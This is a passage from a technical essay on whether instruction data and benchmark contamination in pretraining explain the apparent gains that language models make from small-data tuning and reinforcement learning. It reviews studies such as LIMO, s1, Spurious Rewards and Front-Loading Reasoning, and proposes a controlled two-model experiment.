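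That is about 545 bytes, and most of it is the script. The program that runs the untuned model already takes 2,952 bits, so the improvement took only about 1,400 more, or 176 bytes. That is too little text to teach the model arithmetic, but it is enough to show the model what form an answer should take, which fits the hypothesis well. The 7-billion-parameter version improved similarly in English-to-French translation, where a program of 3,992 bits raised its score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

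Following instructions took more information. On IFEval, which checks whether a reply obeys rules such as using no commas, the top scores took slightly more than 10 million bits, or about 1.25 megabytes. For comparison, LIMA's 750,000 tokens come to about 2.3 million bits if a model compresses the text to 3 bits per token. Top scores on GSM8K also took a lot of information. The smaller OLMo 3 needed about 5 million bits for its best result there and 25 million for its best on IFEval. A short program therefore gets much of the performance out of these models, but reaching their best scores takes far more information.

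IFEval is also a narrow test of an assistant. A randomly initialised OLMo 3 7B, tuned without pretraining, scored 26.6%, although it could hardly have understood the requests. The best score after pretraining was 68.5%. Some rules are easy to follow by accident. For example, a nonsensical reply can still contain no commas.

When the researchers then measured the finished assistants, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought hardly any further improvement. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and that post-training lets a short program reach it. They acknowledge that post-training included training data for both GSM8K and IFEval, which could explain some of the effect.

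The result for stage-1 checkpoints doesn't show the effect of ordinary human text alone. Main pretraining for OLMo 3 and SmolLM3, the other model in the study, includes web text that may contain chatbot conversations, which could have made the programs shorter. TypewriterLM and talkie avoid this problem because they were trained on old text, but the study doesn't include any such models.

The study also doesn't test the checkpoint between mid-training and post-training. After the stage-1 checkpoint, OLMo 3 7B went through 150 billion tokens of mid-training and long-document training, then 45 billion tokens of post-training. For SmolLM3, the corresponding figures were 3.2 trillion tokens and 37.5 billion unique tokens. The drop in program length that Vergara-Browne and colleagues attribute to post-training may therefore have happened partly, or even mostly, before the developers released a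 base model.

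## How far does the problem reach into claims about reasoning?

In 2025, researchers extended the small-data argument from assistant behavior to reasoning, which here means working through a hard problem in writing, often with checks and corrections, before answering. Some tuned a model on about a thousand worked solutions, while others used only reinforcement learning (RL), rewarding the model for right answers. Scores rose sharply, and many concluded that the model had learned to reason in pretraining and that the extra training merely brought this out. This conclusion has the same weakness as LIMA's, because a developer may have put large numbers of problems with written solutions into the pretraining data.

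Most of this work uses competition mathematics, and many of the problems and solutions are on the web, so benchmark contamination is also a risk. A problem with a written solution is instruction data, and it is also contamination if a test includes it. Instruction data can teach a model a method that works on new problems, whereas a memorised answer helps only with the problem it belongs to.

### Two small sets of worked solutions

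Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, started with tens of millions of problems, removed those that models solved too easily, and ended up with 817. They collected solutions from people and from models such as DeepSeek-R1, and favoured those that explained the steps and often verified results. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, chose 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,029 and used solutions written by a Google reasoning model. Their grader marked only 53.6% of these correct, but they kept the rest because they mainly wanted examples of the reasoning process.

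Both teams applied SFT to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and tested the resulting models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), whose 30 problems are harder.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning, in LIMO's tests | 16.5% | 79.4% |
| After 817 examples (LIMO) | 57.1% | 94.8% |
| Before tuning, in s1's tests | 26.7% | 84.0% |
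| After 1,000 examples (s1) | 50.0% | 92.6% |
| The same, made to reason for longer | 56.7% | 93.0% |

For the last row, Muennighoff and colleagues kept the model reasoning by blocking the marker that ends the reasoning and adding the word "Wait". The two starting scores on AIME differ at least partly because Ye and colleagues averaged 16 attempts per problem, while Muennighoff and colleagues made one.

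These are large gains, but neither team began with a base model. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had already been through Qwen's post-training. Muennighoff and colleagues call it "an off-the-shelf pretrained model", which is easy to misread as meaning a base model. The results suggest that the assistant could already do much of what long reasoning requires, but they can't show whether it had learned this from ordinary text, from instruction data in pretraining, or in post-training.

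Ye and colleagues nevertheless credit pretraining, and propose that a few good demonstrations are enough if it has given the model comprehensive knowledge of the subject. To test this, they tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an earlier model of the same size, on the same 817 examples. It reached only 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH-500, so the examples alone were not enough.

Ye and colleagues attribute the gap to better mathematics and code data in Qwen2.5's pretraining. But the two models also had different post-training, and the better data may have included more questions with solutions. Tuning the base versions of both models would have removed the post-training difference, but not any difference in how many questions with solutions they saw in pretraining.

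Both teams took some precautions against contamination. Muennighoff and colleagues removed training examples that overlapped with the test questions, but those questions could still be in Qwen's pretraining data. Ye and colleagues added recent Chinese exams to their tests. On problems from a 2024 Chinese high-school competition, tuning raised the score from 27.3% to 75.4%, so memorised answers probably don't explain most of the gain. Neither team tested whether instruction data in pretraining explains it.

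### RL on a base model

The best-known claim about RL concerns DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying RL to DeepSeek-V3-Base without any SFT first. The finished model, DeepSeek-R1, did use SFT. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* explains that R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek built R1 by first collecting thousands of conversational examples of reasoning, then alternating RL with further SFT.

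DeepSeek's RL method, GRPO, has been widely copied. In the common version for mathematics, each training step works like this:

1. The model writes a group of responses to the same problem.
2. A program gives each response a reward $R_i$, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program compares each reward with the rest of the group:
$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}.$$
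4. Training raises the probability of the tokens in responses with a positive $A_i$ and lowers it for those with a negative one.

If every response in a group is wrong, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. The base model must therefore be able to solve some problems before RL can help, and it matters how it gained that ability.

Many attempts to reproduce R1-Zero used Qwen2.5 base models. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics questions without a template, and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response answered the question or just continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, and Liu and colleagues call it "a nearly pure base model". That phrase describes the model's behaviour, but by DeepSeek's own account its training data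 included chatbot answers from the web.

They then scored two Qwen2.5-Math base models on five mathematics benchmarks, with different prompts. The averages were:

| Prompt | 1.5B parameters | 7B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Four worked examples, then the question | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek's R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen's chat template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| The question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |

Both models did best when given only the question, scoring over 60% higher than with four worked examples. This is surprising for base models, because worked examples normally help show them that an answer should come next.

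Liu and colleagues attribute this to the pretraining data. Qwen had disclosed that it used question-and-answer pairs from its chat model's data to pretrain Qwen2.5-Math. Liu and colleagues suggest that Qwen joined each question to its answer as plain text and trained on both, as in ordinary pretraining. A bare question would then look like the start of a training document. They call the resulting base models "SFT-like" even without a template.

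This explanation concerns instruction data, not contamination. The use of such pairs is documented, but their layout is a guess that Liu and colleagues did not test. The guess also leaves open how much of the models' mathematical skill came from the pairs rather than from other text.

The choice of prompt can make RL look more powerful than it is. With the R1 template, the 7B model averages zero before RL, but it scores 38.2 when given the questions without a template. RL can therefore raise the score steeply by teaching the model to handle the template, without teaching it any new mathematics. Liu and colleagues also show that longer responses, which many took as a sign of deeper reasoning, can come from a flaw in GRPO. The method divides the penalty for a wrong response by the response's length, so long wrong responses are penalized less per token.

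RL can still improve models from other families. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports significant accuracy gains from RL without SFT across diverse base models, and argues that RL did more than make the models choose better among answers they could already give. In another experiment by Liu and colleagues, additional mathematics pretraining raised the performance that Llama 3.2 3B could reach with RL, so the result of RL depends heavily on earlier training.

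### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much the rewards themselves contribute. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO five times, changing only the rule for giving a reward. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| The model gets a reward if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| the answer is right | 29.1 |
| the answer matches its own most common earlier answer | 27.1 |
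| the answer matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| the response puts an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss contain no information about mathematics, yet they produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. The model must already have been able to solve the additional problems it got right, at least under some conditions.

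The effect depended on the model family. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. OLMo 2 improved significantly only when the rewards were correct, and the Llama 3 models mostly stayed level or got worse with random and wrong rewards. Shao and colleagues infer that differences in pretraining explain at least part of this variation. OLMo 2's mid-training included part of Flan, so exposure to instruction data alone can't explain the difference. If such data is responsible, its subject or form must matter.

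They examined one habit of Qwen2.5-Math in detail. In 65% of its MATH-500 responses, the model wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it had no way to run the code. It was right in 60.9% of the responses with code and 28.0% of those without. After training with random or wrong rewards, about 90% or more of the responses contained code. If the two accuracy figures had stayed the same, a rise to 90% would have given a score of

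$$0.9 \times 60.9 + 0.1 \times 28.0 \approx 57.6,$$

a gain of about 8 points. Even with code in every response, the gain would have been only 11.5. More frequent code therefore explains at most about half of the 21.4 points from random rewards, unless the quality of the reasoning also changed.

Much of the rest may come from the prompt. Shao and colleagues used Qwen's default system prompt. In Liu and colleagues' tests, removing Qwen's template raised the same model's MATH-500 score from 50.6% to 69.0% without any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a later post by Shao's team, reports a gain of 19.4 points from replacing the default prompt with one unrelated to the task. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise several RL papers, including Shao and colleagues' paper, for using baseline scores that are too low. They argue that RL training should at least beat a good prompt before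 anyone claims it improves reasoning.

Random rewards can have a systematic effect because GRPO limits how far a token's probability may move in one update. Normally, the upward and downward pushes from random rewards cancel out. Once a token's probability has risen by more than a set fraction, say 20%, GRPO ignores further upward pushes but keeps the downward ones. If it has fallen by more than 20%, GRPO ignores further downward pushes. A token that started at 0.5 therefore tends to stay between 0.4 and 0.6. For a token that started at 0.85, the upper limit is

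$$0.85 \times 1.2 = 1.02,$$

which no probability can reach. The upper limit never comes into play, while the lower one still does, so the token's probability tends to rise.

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues use this bias to explain the gains from random rewards. GRPO strengthens what the model was already likely to write, which could be a memorised answer, a habit from instruction data, or a method learned from ordinary textbooks. The mechanism works the same way in each case, so we can't tell from the gains which one the model had learned.

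### Contamination or competence?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, attribute the random-reward gains to contamination. They gave each model the first 60% of a test problem and checked whether it could complete the problem word for word. The table shows how often this worked:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (another competition) | 42.2% | 0% |
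| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems. Its failure on the newer tests makes it unlikely that it was just good at guessing how such problems end. This is strong evidence that the pretraining data contained many MATH-500 problems. Wu and colleagues suspect that some came from code repositories that store benchmark problems with their solutions.

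Wu and colleagues then built a test that Qwen could not have seen, using randomly generated arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps. RL with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on expressions of 5 and 10 steps. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. They conclude that the gains from random rewards on MATH-500 came from recalling leaked answers.

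This doesn't fully follow, because the two tests differ in more than contamination. A long expression with an answer such as 6490.42220471333 is very different from a competition problem. Wu and colleagues report that the model's token probabilities were typically about 0.5 on the 10-step expressions and much higher on correct MATH-500 answers. According to their account of GRPO, random rewards should help only when these probabilities are already high. Memorisation can make them high, but so can training on similar problems.

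AIME 2025 is a better-matched comparison because its problems are newer than the models. Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards had a clear advantage there, while the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. On AIME 2024, random and wrong rewards had each raised it by 10.2 points. This difference fits the contamination account, although a 30-problem exam gives noisy results and the two years may differ in difficulty.

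Question-and-answer text in pretraining seems a more natural explanation than contamination for Qwen's preference for bare questions. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 21.3% on Minerva with bare questions and 10.7% after four worked examples. Yet Minerva showed almost no sign of leakage in the completion test, although the test could have missed a reworded leak.

Wu and colleagues don't test for instruction data. They assume the Qwen base models had never seen a dialogue template, and they cite the poor results with the chat template as a reason to distrust the starting scores in RL papers.

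Later work has not settled the matter. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches for the model layers involved in memorisation, but it counts every question that the model got wrong before RL and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes part of what it needs to show. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its RL data was uncontaminated because none of it appears in the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. That depends on the list being complete, and even if the RL data was uncontaminated, test problems could still have been in the pretraining data.

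The most direct challenge comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, a different team. They argue that random rewards work when a model is already competent at the task, whether or not the test has leaked. They measure competence by pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If $c$ of $n$ sampled responses to a problem are right, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

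A model with 2 right responses out of 16 has a pass@8 of 77%, so a model can have a high pass@k even if it usually fails on the first attempt.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with various rewards and tested them on mathematics and on logic tasks, including KOR-Bench, a benchmark meant to test reasoning separately from prior knowledge. They repeated the completion test on KOR-Bench's Operation and Puzzle questions, and neither model completed any question word for word. Both models were competent at Operation and weak at Puzzle.

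| Task and model | Before RL | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen | 40.8% | 57.5% | 71.0% |
| MATH-500, Llama | 32.5% | 26.8% | 38.6% |
| Operation, Qwen | 27.2% | 53.6% | 82.4% |
| Operation, Llama | 60.4% | 69.2% | 76.0% |
| Puzzle, Qwen | 0.8% | 1.2% | 16.8% |
| Puzzle, Llama | 2.0% | 0.8% | 15.6% |

Random rewards helped both models on Operation, a task with no sign of leakage, and helped Qwen more there than on MATH-500. So contamination doesn't seem to be necessary for the effect, which isn't confined to Qwen. Correct rewards still worked better everywhere, and on Puzzle only they clearly helped.

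The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained on a single well-chosen mathematics problem. Qwen's MATH-500 score rose to 65.2%, most of the way to the 71.0% it reached with the full training set, while Llama's fell slightly, to 30.3%. The effect of training on one example therefore depends heavily on the model, as it did when Ye and colleagues trained two generations of Qwen on the same 817 examples.

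Competence doesn't predict every result. On BBH, a set of multi-step reasoning tasks, Qwen started at 45.2%, higher than on MATH-500, but random rewards lowered its score to 32.7%. The researchers use pass@k to class BBH as a weak task for both models, so their account relies on a measure that can differ from ordinary accuracy.

Competence and instruction data are also compatible explanations, because competence describes what a model can do before RL, and instruction data is one possible reason why it can. *Mirage or Method?* suggests that developers could strengthen a model in a particular field during mid-training, so that RL then works with little data and perhaps even inaccurate rewards. The paper gives good evidence that contamination isn't necessary, but it doesn't test where the competence came from, and its Llama model had also been through post-training.

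### An older model and a documented one

Researchers can limit these doubts by applying RL to an older model, as DeepSeek did in a control run for its peer-reviewed R1 paper. If such a model still learns to reason, the ability can't have come from the outputs of later reasoning models. The model could still have been trained on older instruction data, or on older test problems such as MATH, which dates from 2021.

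The Allen Institute chose a documented model instead. Ettinger and colleagues point out that the leading open RL methods start from models whose developers don't reveal their pretraining or mid-training data. Leaked test problems may then make random rewards look as good as correct ones, and a better prompt may account for more of the improvement than RL does. To avoid this, they applied RL directly to the OLMo 3 base model and published the RL data and code. The resulting models, called OLMo 3 RL-Zero, include versions for mathematics, code, precise instruction following and general chat, and one trained on a mixture of all four.

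Anyone can search OLMo 3's training data for test problems, so these models are a much better control for contamination than Qwen2.5. They are a poor control for instruction data because, although RL-Zero skips the SFT stage, the base model was already trained on 3.3 million thinking traces during mid-training, about 4,000 times as many examples as Ye and colleagues used.

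## How can the effect of early instruction data be separated from that of ordinary pretraining?

The Allen Institute's records show that OLMo 3 trained on instruction data, but not how the model would behave without it. To find out, a researcher would need to train a second model in the same way, but with no instruction data in pretraining. The researcher would then tune copies of both models on 0, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and score every copy on the same new requests.

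### Two models and four tuning sets

Suppose the experiment gives these scores out of 100. All of them are invented.

| Tuning examples | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 10 | 22 | 40 | 50 |
| Model with early instruction data | 35 | 42 | 50 | 54 |
| Lead from early data | 25 | 20 | 10 | 4 |

With 1,000 examples, the clean model gains 30 points and the exposed model gains only 15. The exposed model still finishes 10 points ahead, so its early data did help. Its gain is smaller because it started 25 points ahead and kept only 10 of them. If $s_0(n)$ is the clean model's score after $n$ examples, $s_1(n)$ the exposed model's, and $E(n)$ the lead, then

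$$\underbrace{s_1(n)-s_1(0)}_{15} \;=\; \underbrace{s_0(n)-s_0(0)}_{30} \;-\; \underbrace{\bigl[E(0)-E(n)\bigr]}_{25-10}.$$

Whenever tuning narrows the lead, the exposed model's gain understates what the same examples do for a clean model.

A researcher who had only the exposed model would make two errors, both favouring the superficial alignment hypothesis. Tuning would appear to add little because the base model already scores 35, and the researcher would credit ordinary text with all 35 points, although it supplied only 10. The researcher would also overestimate the effect of a small tuning set, because the exposed model reaches 50 with 1,000 examples, while the clean model needs 10,000.

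The model trained without instruction data needs other text in its place. If it gets more web text, any difference between the two models could come from the instruction data's format or from its content, since worked answers also contain facts and arithmetic. A third model, trained on the same material rewritten as plain articles, would separate these effects. All the models need the same learning-rate schedule, and their shared corpus should predate ChatGPT, because later web text can include chatbot output.

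A developer could save compute by starting all the models from one stage-1 checkpoint and varying only the mid-training. The two versions of Index-1.9B differ in roughly this way, so they would suit such a tuning experiment.

### A test with LIMA's examples

Several experiments come close to this design. OLMo 3's developers removed the instruction data from mid-training, but also removed the thinking traces. Cheng and colleagues changed only the pretraining data, but tracked the tuning only through MMLU scores, which were near chance. Kodama and Oda's results resemble the invented table, but some of their starting models may already have been trained on instruction data.

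The closest experiment is in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, which trained models of up to 1 billion parameters from scratch on 128 billion tokens of C4, a web dataset that predates ChatGPT. In one version, Flan made up 5% of the text from step 40,000 of about 61,000. That is about 2.2 billion Flan tokens, twice the amount of Tulu 3 data in OLMo 3's mid-training. A control model continued on C4 alone. After fine-tuning on LIMA's examples, both 1-billion-parameter models had a loss of 3.316 on held-out LIMA text, averaged over five runs.

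The early instruction data barely changed the LIMA loss, but that loss mostly reflects how well a model predicts the wording of long answers, so it could miss a change in whether the model answers at all. If early data made the first token of a 500-token reply about seven times as likely and changed nothing else, the model would start the right kind of reply far more often, yet its average loss would fall by only 0.004. The other mixtures in the study, including code and web text, moved the LIMA loss by similarly tiny amounts.

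The kind of data may matter too. Code in mid-training cut the loss after tuning on Python from 2.174 to 1.888, and mathematics cut the loss after tuning on GSM8K from 0.942 to 0.851. The gains were larger when the mid-training data was closer in vocabulary to the tuning set than C4 was. If this closeness explains the gains, Flan's templated tasks would be of little help to a model later tuned on forum answers and wikiHow articles. A collection built for assistants, such as Tulu 3, might help more.

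### Reasoning data that tuning did not replace

Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, found a large and lasting effect. They trained four models with 8 billion parameters for 1 trillion tokens each. The baseline trained only on a general corpus. For the other three, 20% of the tokens came from questions with reasoned answers:

- A diverse set, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Pretraining-SFT-v1, which also went into EngGPT2.
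- A narrow set of 1.2 million long solutions by strong models, most of them in mathematics.
- Both sets combined.

All four models then went through SFT on the narrow set. The table gives the average score over mathematics, science, code and instruction following, and shows the score on IFEval, the instruction-following test, separately.

| Reasoning data in pretraining | Average after SFT | IFEval after SFT |
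|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 30.6 |
| None, with twice as much SFT | 34.0 | 32.7 |
| Narrow set | 37.3 | 34.1 |
| Diverse set | 46.7 | 46.8 |
| Both sets | 50.9 | 49.8 |

Doubling the SFT data raised the baseline by 4 points but still left it behind the weakest of the other models. (The paper reports a gain of 7.4 points, but from a lower baseline score that appears to be an average over three SFT sets.) Akter and colleagues conclude that SFT can't make up for a pretraining corpus without reasoning data. Washbourne and colleagues followed this study when they designed ZAYA1-8B's pretraining.

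Even after its SFT was doubled, however, the baseline had seen much less reasoning data than the other models. They had trained on 200 billion tokens of it, a fifth of 1 trillion, before SFT began. SFT used 4.8 million examples, or about 48 billion tokens at 10,000 tokens each, so doubling it brought the baseline to roughly 96 billion. The result shows that early reasoning data helped more than this much extra tuning, but not that no amount of tuning could replace it. The general corpus may also have contained some questions and answers, in which case the baseline had some early instruction data too and the full effect of such data could be larger than measured.

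Instruction following, the ability closest to the small-data results, seems easier to recover. After SFT on the narrow set, the baseline was 13 points behind the average of the other three models on IFEval. The paper also reports averages that appear to cover SFT on the narrow set, the diverse set and the two combined. If so, the baseline scored about 51 on IFEval after tuning on the diverse and combined sets, and the other models about 56. Much of the 13-point gap would then come from tuning on mathematics, which gave the baseline little practice in following varied requests.

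Akter and colleagues also applied RL to the baseline and to the model pretrained on both sets, and write that the gap between them kept growing. Individual tests give a less uniform picture. Each cell shows the baseline's score first:

| Test | Before SFT | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 59.7 / 85.1 | 81.2 / 92.8 | 83.8 / 93.1 |
| MATH-500 | 34.6 / 59.6 | 69.9 / 90.9 | 72.1 / 87.1 |
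| MMLU | 61.7 / 65.4 | 52.1 / 73.5 | 41.1 / 72.9 |

On GSM8K, SFT added more than 21 points to the baseline and fewer than 8 to the model with early data, much as in the invented example. On MMLU, the early-data model's lead grew from 4 points to 32, mostly because the baseline's score fell sharply. The researchers changed their testing software after the first column, and a model is unlikely to lose a third of its knowledge during SFT and RL, so the baseline may have stopped giving its answers in the expected form. Over all eight tests used after RL, the lead fell from 20.8 points before RL to 18.7 after it.

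The null result with Flan and the large effect here are hard to compare directly. Akter and colleagues used about ninety times as much early data, spread it over the whole of pretraining, trained a model eight times as large, and measured accuracy instead of loss. Their early data also resembled the SFT data and the tests.

### Moving the data instead of adding it

In both experiments, the models given the data early also trained on more of it in total than the comparison models did. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) held the total fixed. They pretrained 135-million-parameter models on about 10 billion tokens of C4. A fraction $\lambda$ of a small set of texts about music went into pretraining and the rest into post-training, so every model trained on each text once. They then fine-tuned each model on chemistry.

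Models that had seen more of the music text during pretraining predicted such text worse immediately after post-training, but better after the later chemistry training. Keeping all the music text for post-training ($\lambda = 0$) therefore gave the best result at first, although getting the best result after the chemistry training required putting at least some of the music text into pretraining.

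In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues continued post-training until it brought no further improvement. All the models then predicted music text about equally well, however much of it they had seen in pretraining, and early data showed a benefit only after the models were trained on chemistry. If instruction data works the same way, two models could score equally after tuning on 1,000 examples but differ in how well they retain the behaviour after further training. The two-model experiment should therefore finish by tuning both models on something unrelated and testing them again. Early exposure also improved retention in broader trials, which included Flan as the post-training data and some models with 1 billion parameters, but those trials didn't hold the total fixed.

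To explain the effect, Feng and colleagues analyse a simplified network with two linear layers, in which each feature's strength is a product of two weights, $ab$. Each training step changes $a$ in proportion to $b$, and $b$ in proportion to $a$, so if both are zero, neither changes. Suppose a feature has strength $\beta$ in the music text and is absent from everything else. If music makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of pretraining, the feature's effective strength there is $\alpha\beta$, and a small $\alpha$ can be enough for the network to learn it. Without music in pretraining, the feature stays at zero throughout post-training. The network can then improve on music only by changing features that other texts also use, and training on chemistry changes those features again.

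Post-training in this network can't build a feature from nothing, a limit that resembles the superficial alignment hypothesis. But the early music text supplies the missing feature. A real language model isn't linear, and its weights don't start at exactly zero, so post-training may well be able to do more there.

### Giving every model the same practice

Training pairs of models is expensive, and researchers often have to compare existing ones whose data they can't inspect. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, suggest giving all of them the same practice before the comparison. They collected 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and fitted their accuracy $A$ on a benchmark to

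$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon.$$

Here $C$ is pretraining compute, $c_e$ the compute at which scores start to rise above guessing, $r$ the accuracy of guessing, and $\varepsilon$ noise. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. The researchers chose that date because developers then began to report practices such as putting instruction data into pretraining. According to the paper, pretraining for Qwen 1.5, one of the newer families, explicitly included such data.

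| Benchmark | Newer models' advantage, in points | After the same task training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The task training consisted of three passes over about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU, or about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models gained far more from it than newer ones, as in the invented table. As a check, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues created the difference themselves by training copies of older models on the same tasks. The copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. When both groups were trained further, the gap disappeared.

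Contamination doesn't explain the advantage well. ARC and HellaSwag normally score a model by the probability it gives each answer, and newer models had no significant lead in that format. They led significantly only when the researchers listed the same answers as lettered choices. On MMLU, the lead disappeared when the researchers removed the letters. Evidently, the newer models were better at multiple-choice tests but hadn't learned more of the answers.

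Equal training closed the gap here, but extra SFT did not for Akter and colleagues, probably because the early data had taught different skills. A model can learn to choose the letter of a multiple-choice answer from a modest number of examples, but it needs much more practice to write long mathematical solutions. The amount of training matters even for the easier skill. Among the older models, 6,400 examples cut $c_e$, the compute needed to beat guessing on MMLU, by a little more than half, while 64,000 cut it by about 96%. Training a newer model on 1,000 examples would probably leave much of its head start.

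The date is only a stand-in for exposure, since newer models differ from older ones in other ways too. The adjustment is still useful for comparing models, because it shows which ones remain better when all have had the same practice. But it is designed to remove the advantage of earlier exposure, so it can't show how close ordinary text brings a model to being an assistant before anyone tunes it.

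### When the test is in the corpus

Benchmark contamination can make the gain from tuning look larger or smaller than it is. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on corpora containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. They then ran SFT on the separate MATH training set and measured the models' loss on the test solutions.

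SFT lowered the loss when the pretraining corpus contained fewer than ten copies, had no effect at ten, and raised the loss above ten. For the largest model, ten copies make up about 0.2% of the pretraining tokens.

The SFT data was the same in every case and wasn't itself harmful. When Schaeffer and colleagues changed the numbers in the test problems so that no model could have memorised the solutions, SFT lowered the loss in 14 of 17 conditions. The contaminated models were learning to solve such problems while forgetting the solutions they had memorised, and in models this small the forgetting had the larger effect. The experiment measured the effect of SFT in loss, and the result may differ in larger models.

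This matters for the two-model experiment because instruction data can contain test questions. Ettinger and colleagues found whole test sets in Flan. If test questions entered only the exposed model's corpus, they would raise its score before tuning, and tuning might then seem useless or even harmful. A researcher would have to remove the overlapping items or write new questions.

Raising the sampling temperature is another check. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models trained on at most ten copies, but cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.

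### Does instruction data in pretraining count as pretraining?

Even if the experiment produced exactly the results in the invented table, people could disagree about what they meant for the superficial alignment hypothesis. As worded, the hypothesis allows any kind of text in pretraining, including questions with answers, so a defender can count all 35 of the exposed model's initial points as support. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues similarly consider preparing models for tests acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They compare it to training at altitude, which the organisers of the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City did not ban.

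But this defence depends on where a developer says pretraining ends. MiniCPM's developers used similar SFT data before and after that point. *Midtraining Bridges* treats mid-training as a phase between pretraining and post-training. By that definition, OLMo 3 learned from 1.45 million Tulu 3 examples after pretraining. Whatever it learned from them would then count against the hypothesis instead of for it, even though the model's weights would be the same.

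Critics can also reply that the hypothesis was interesting because ordinary text seemed to be enough to prepare a model to become an assistant. It was surprising that LIMA's base model needed only a thousand examples to become a fairly good one. This also matters in practice, because someone who trains a model on old books, or in a language with few chatbot transcripts, needs to know whether a thousand examples will be enough without early instruction data.

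So there are two claims, one about pretraining of any kind and one about ordinary text. They lead to different predictions for the scores after 1,000 examples:

| Clean model | Exposed model | "Any pretraining is enough" | "Ordinary text is enough" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 50 | Fits | Fits |
| 40 | 50 | Fits | Fits for the most part |
| 15 | 50 | Fits | Fails |
| 15 | 20, then 60 with 10,000 examples | In trouble | In trouble |

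The claim about any pretraining implies little about the clean model. If that model stayed at 15, a defender could say its pretraining had lacked the necessary material. Only the exposed model's results could count against this claim, for example if the model needed many thousands of examples to acquire abilities it had shown no sign of before. The program-length measure used by Vergara-Browne and colleagues fits this claim best, since it does not depend on where a model's abilities came from.

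The claim about ordinary text depends mainly on the clean model's score. If the clean model scores 40 and the exposed model scores 50, supporters of the claim could say that ordinary text and 1,000 examples were enough to reach four fifths of the exposed model's score, while critics could point to the 10-point gap. It would help if both sides agreed before the experiment on how large a gap would count against the claim.
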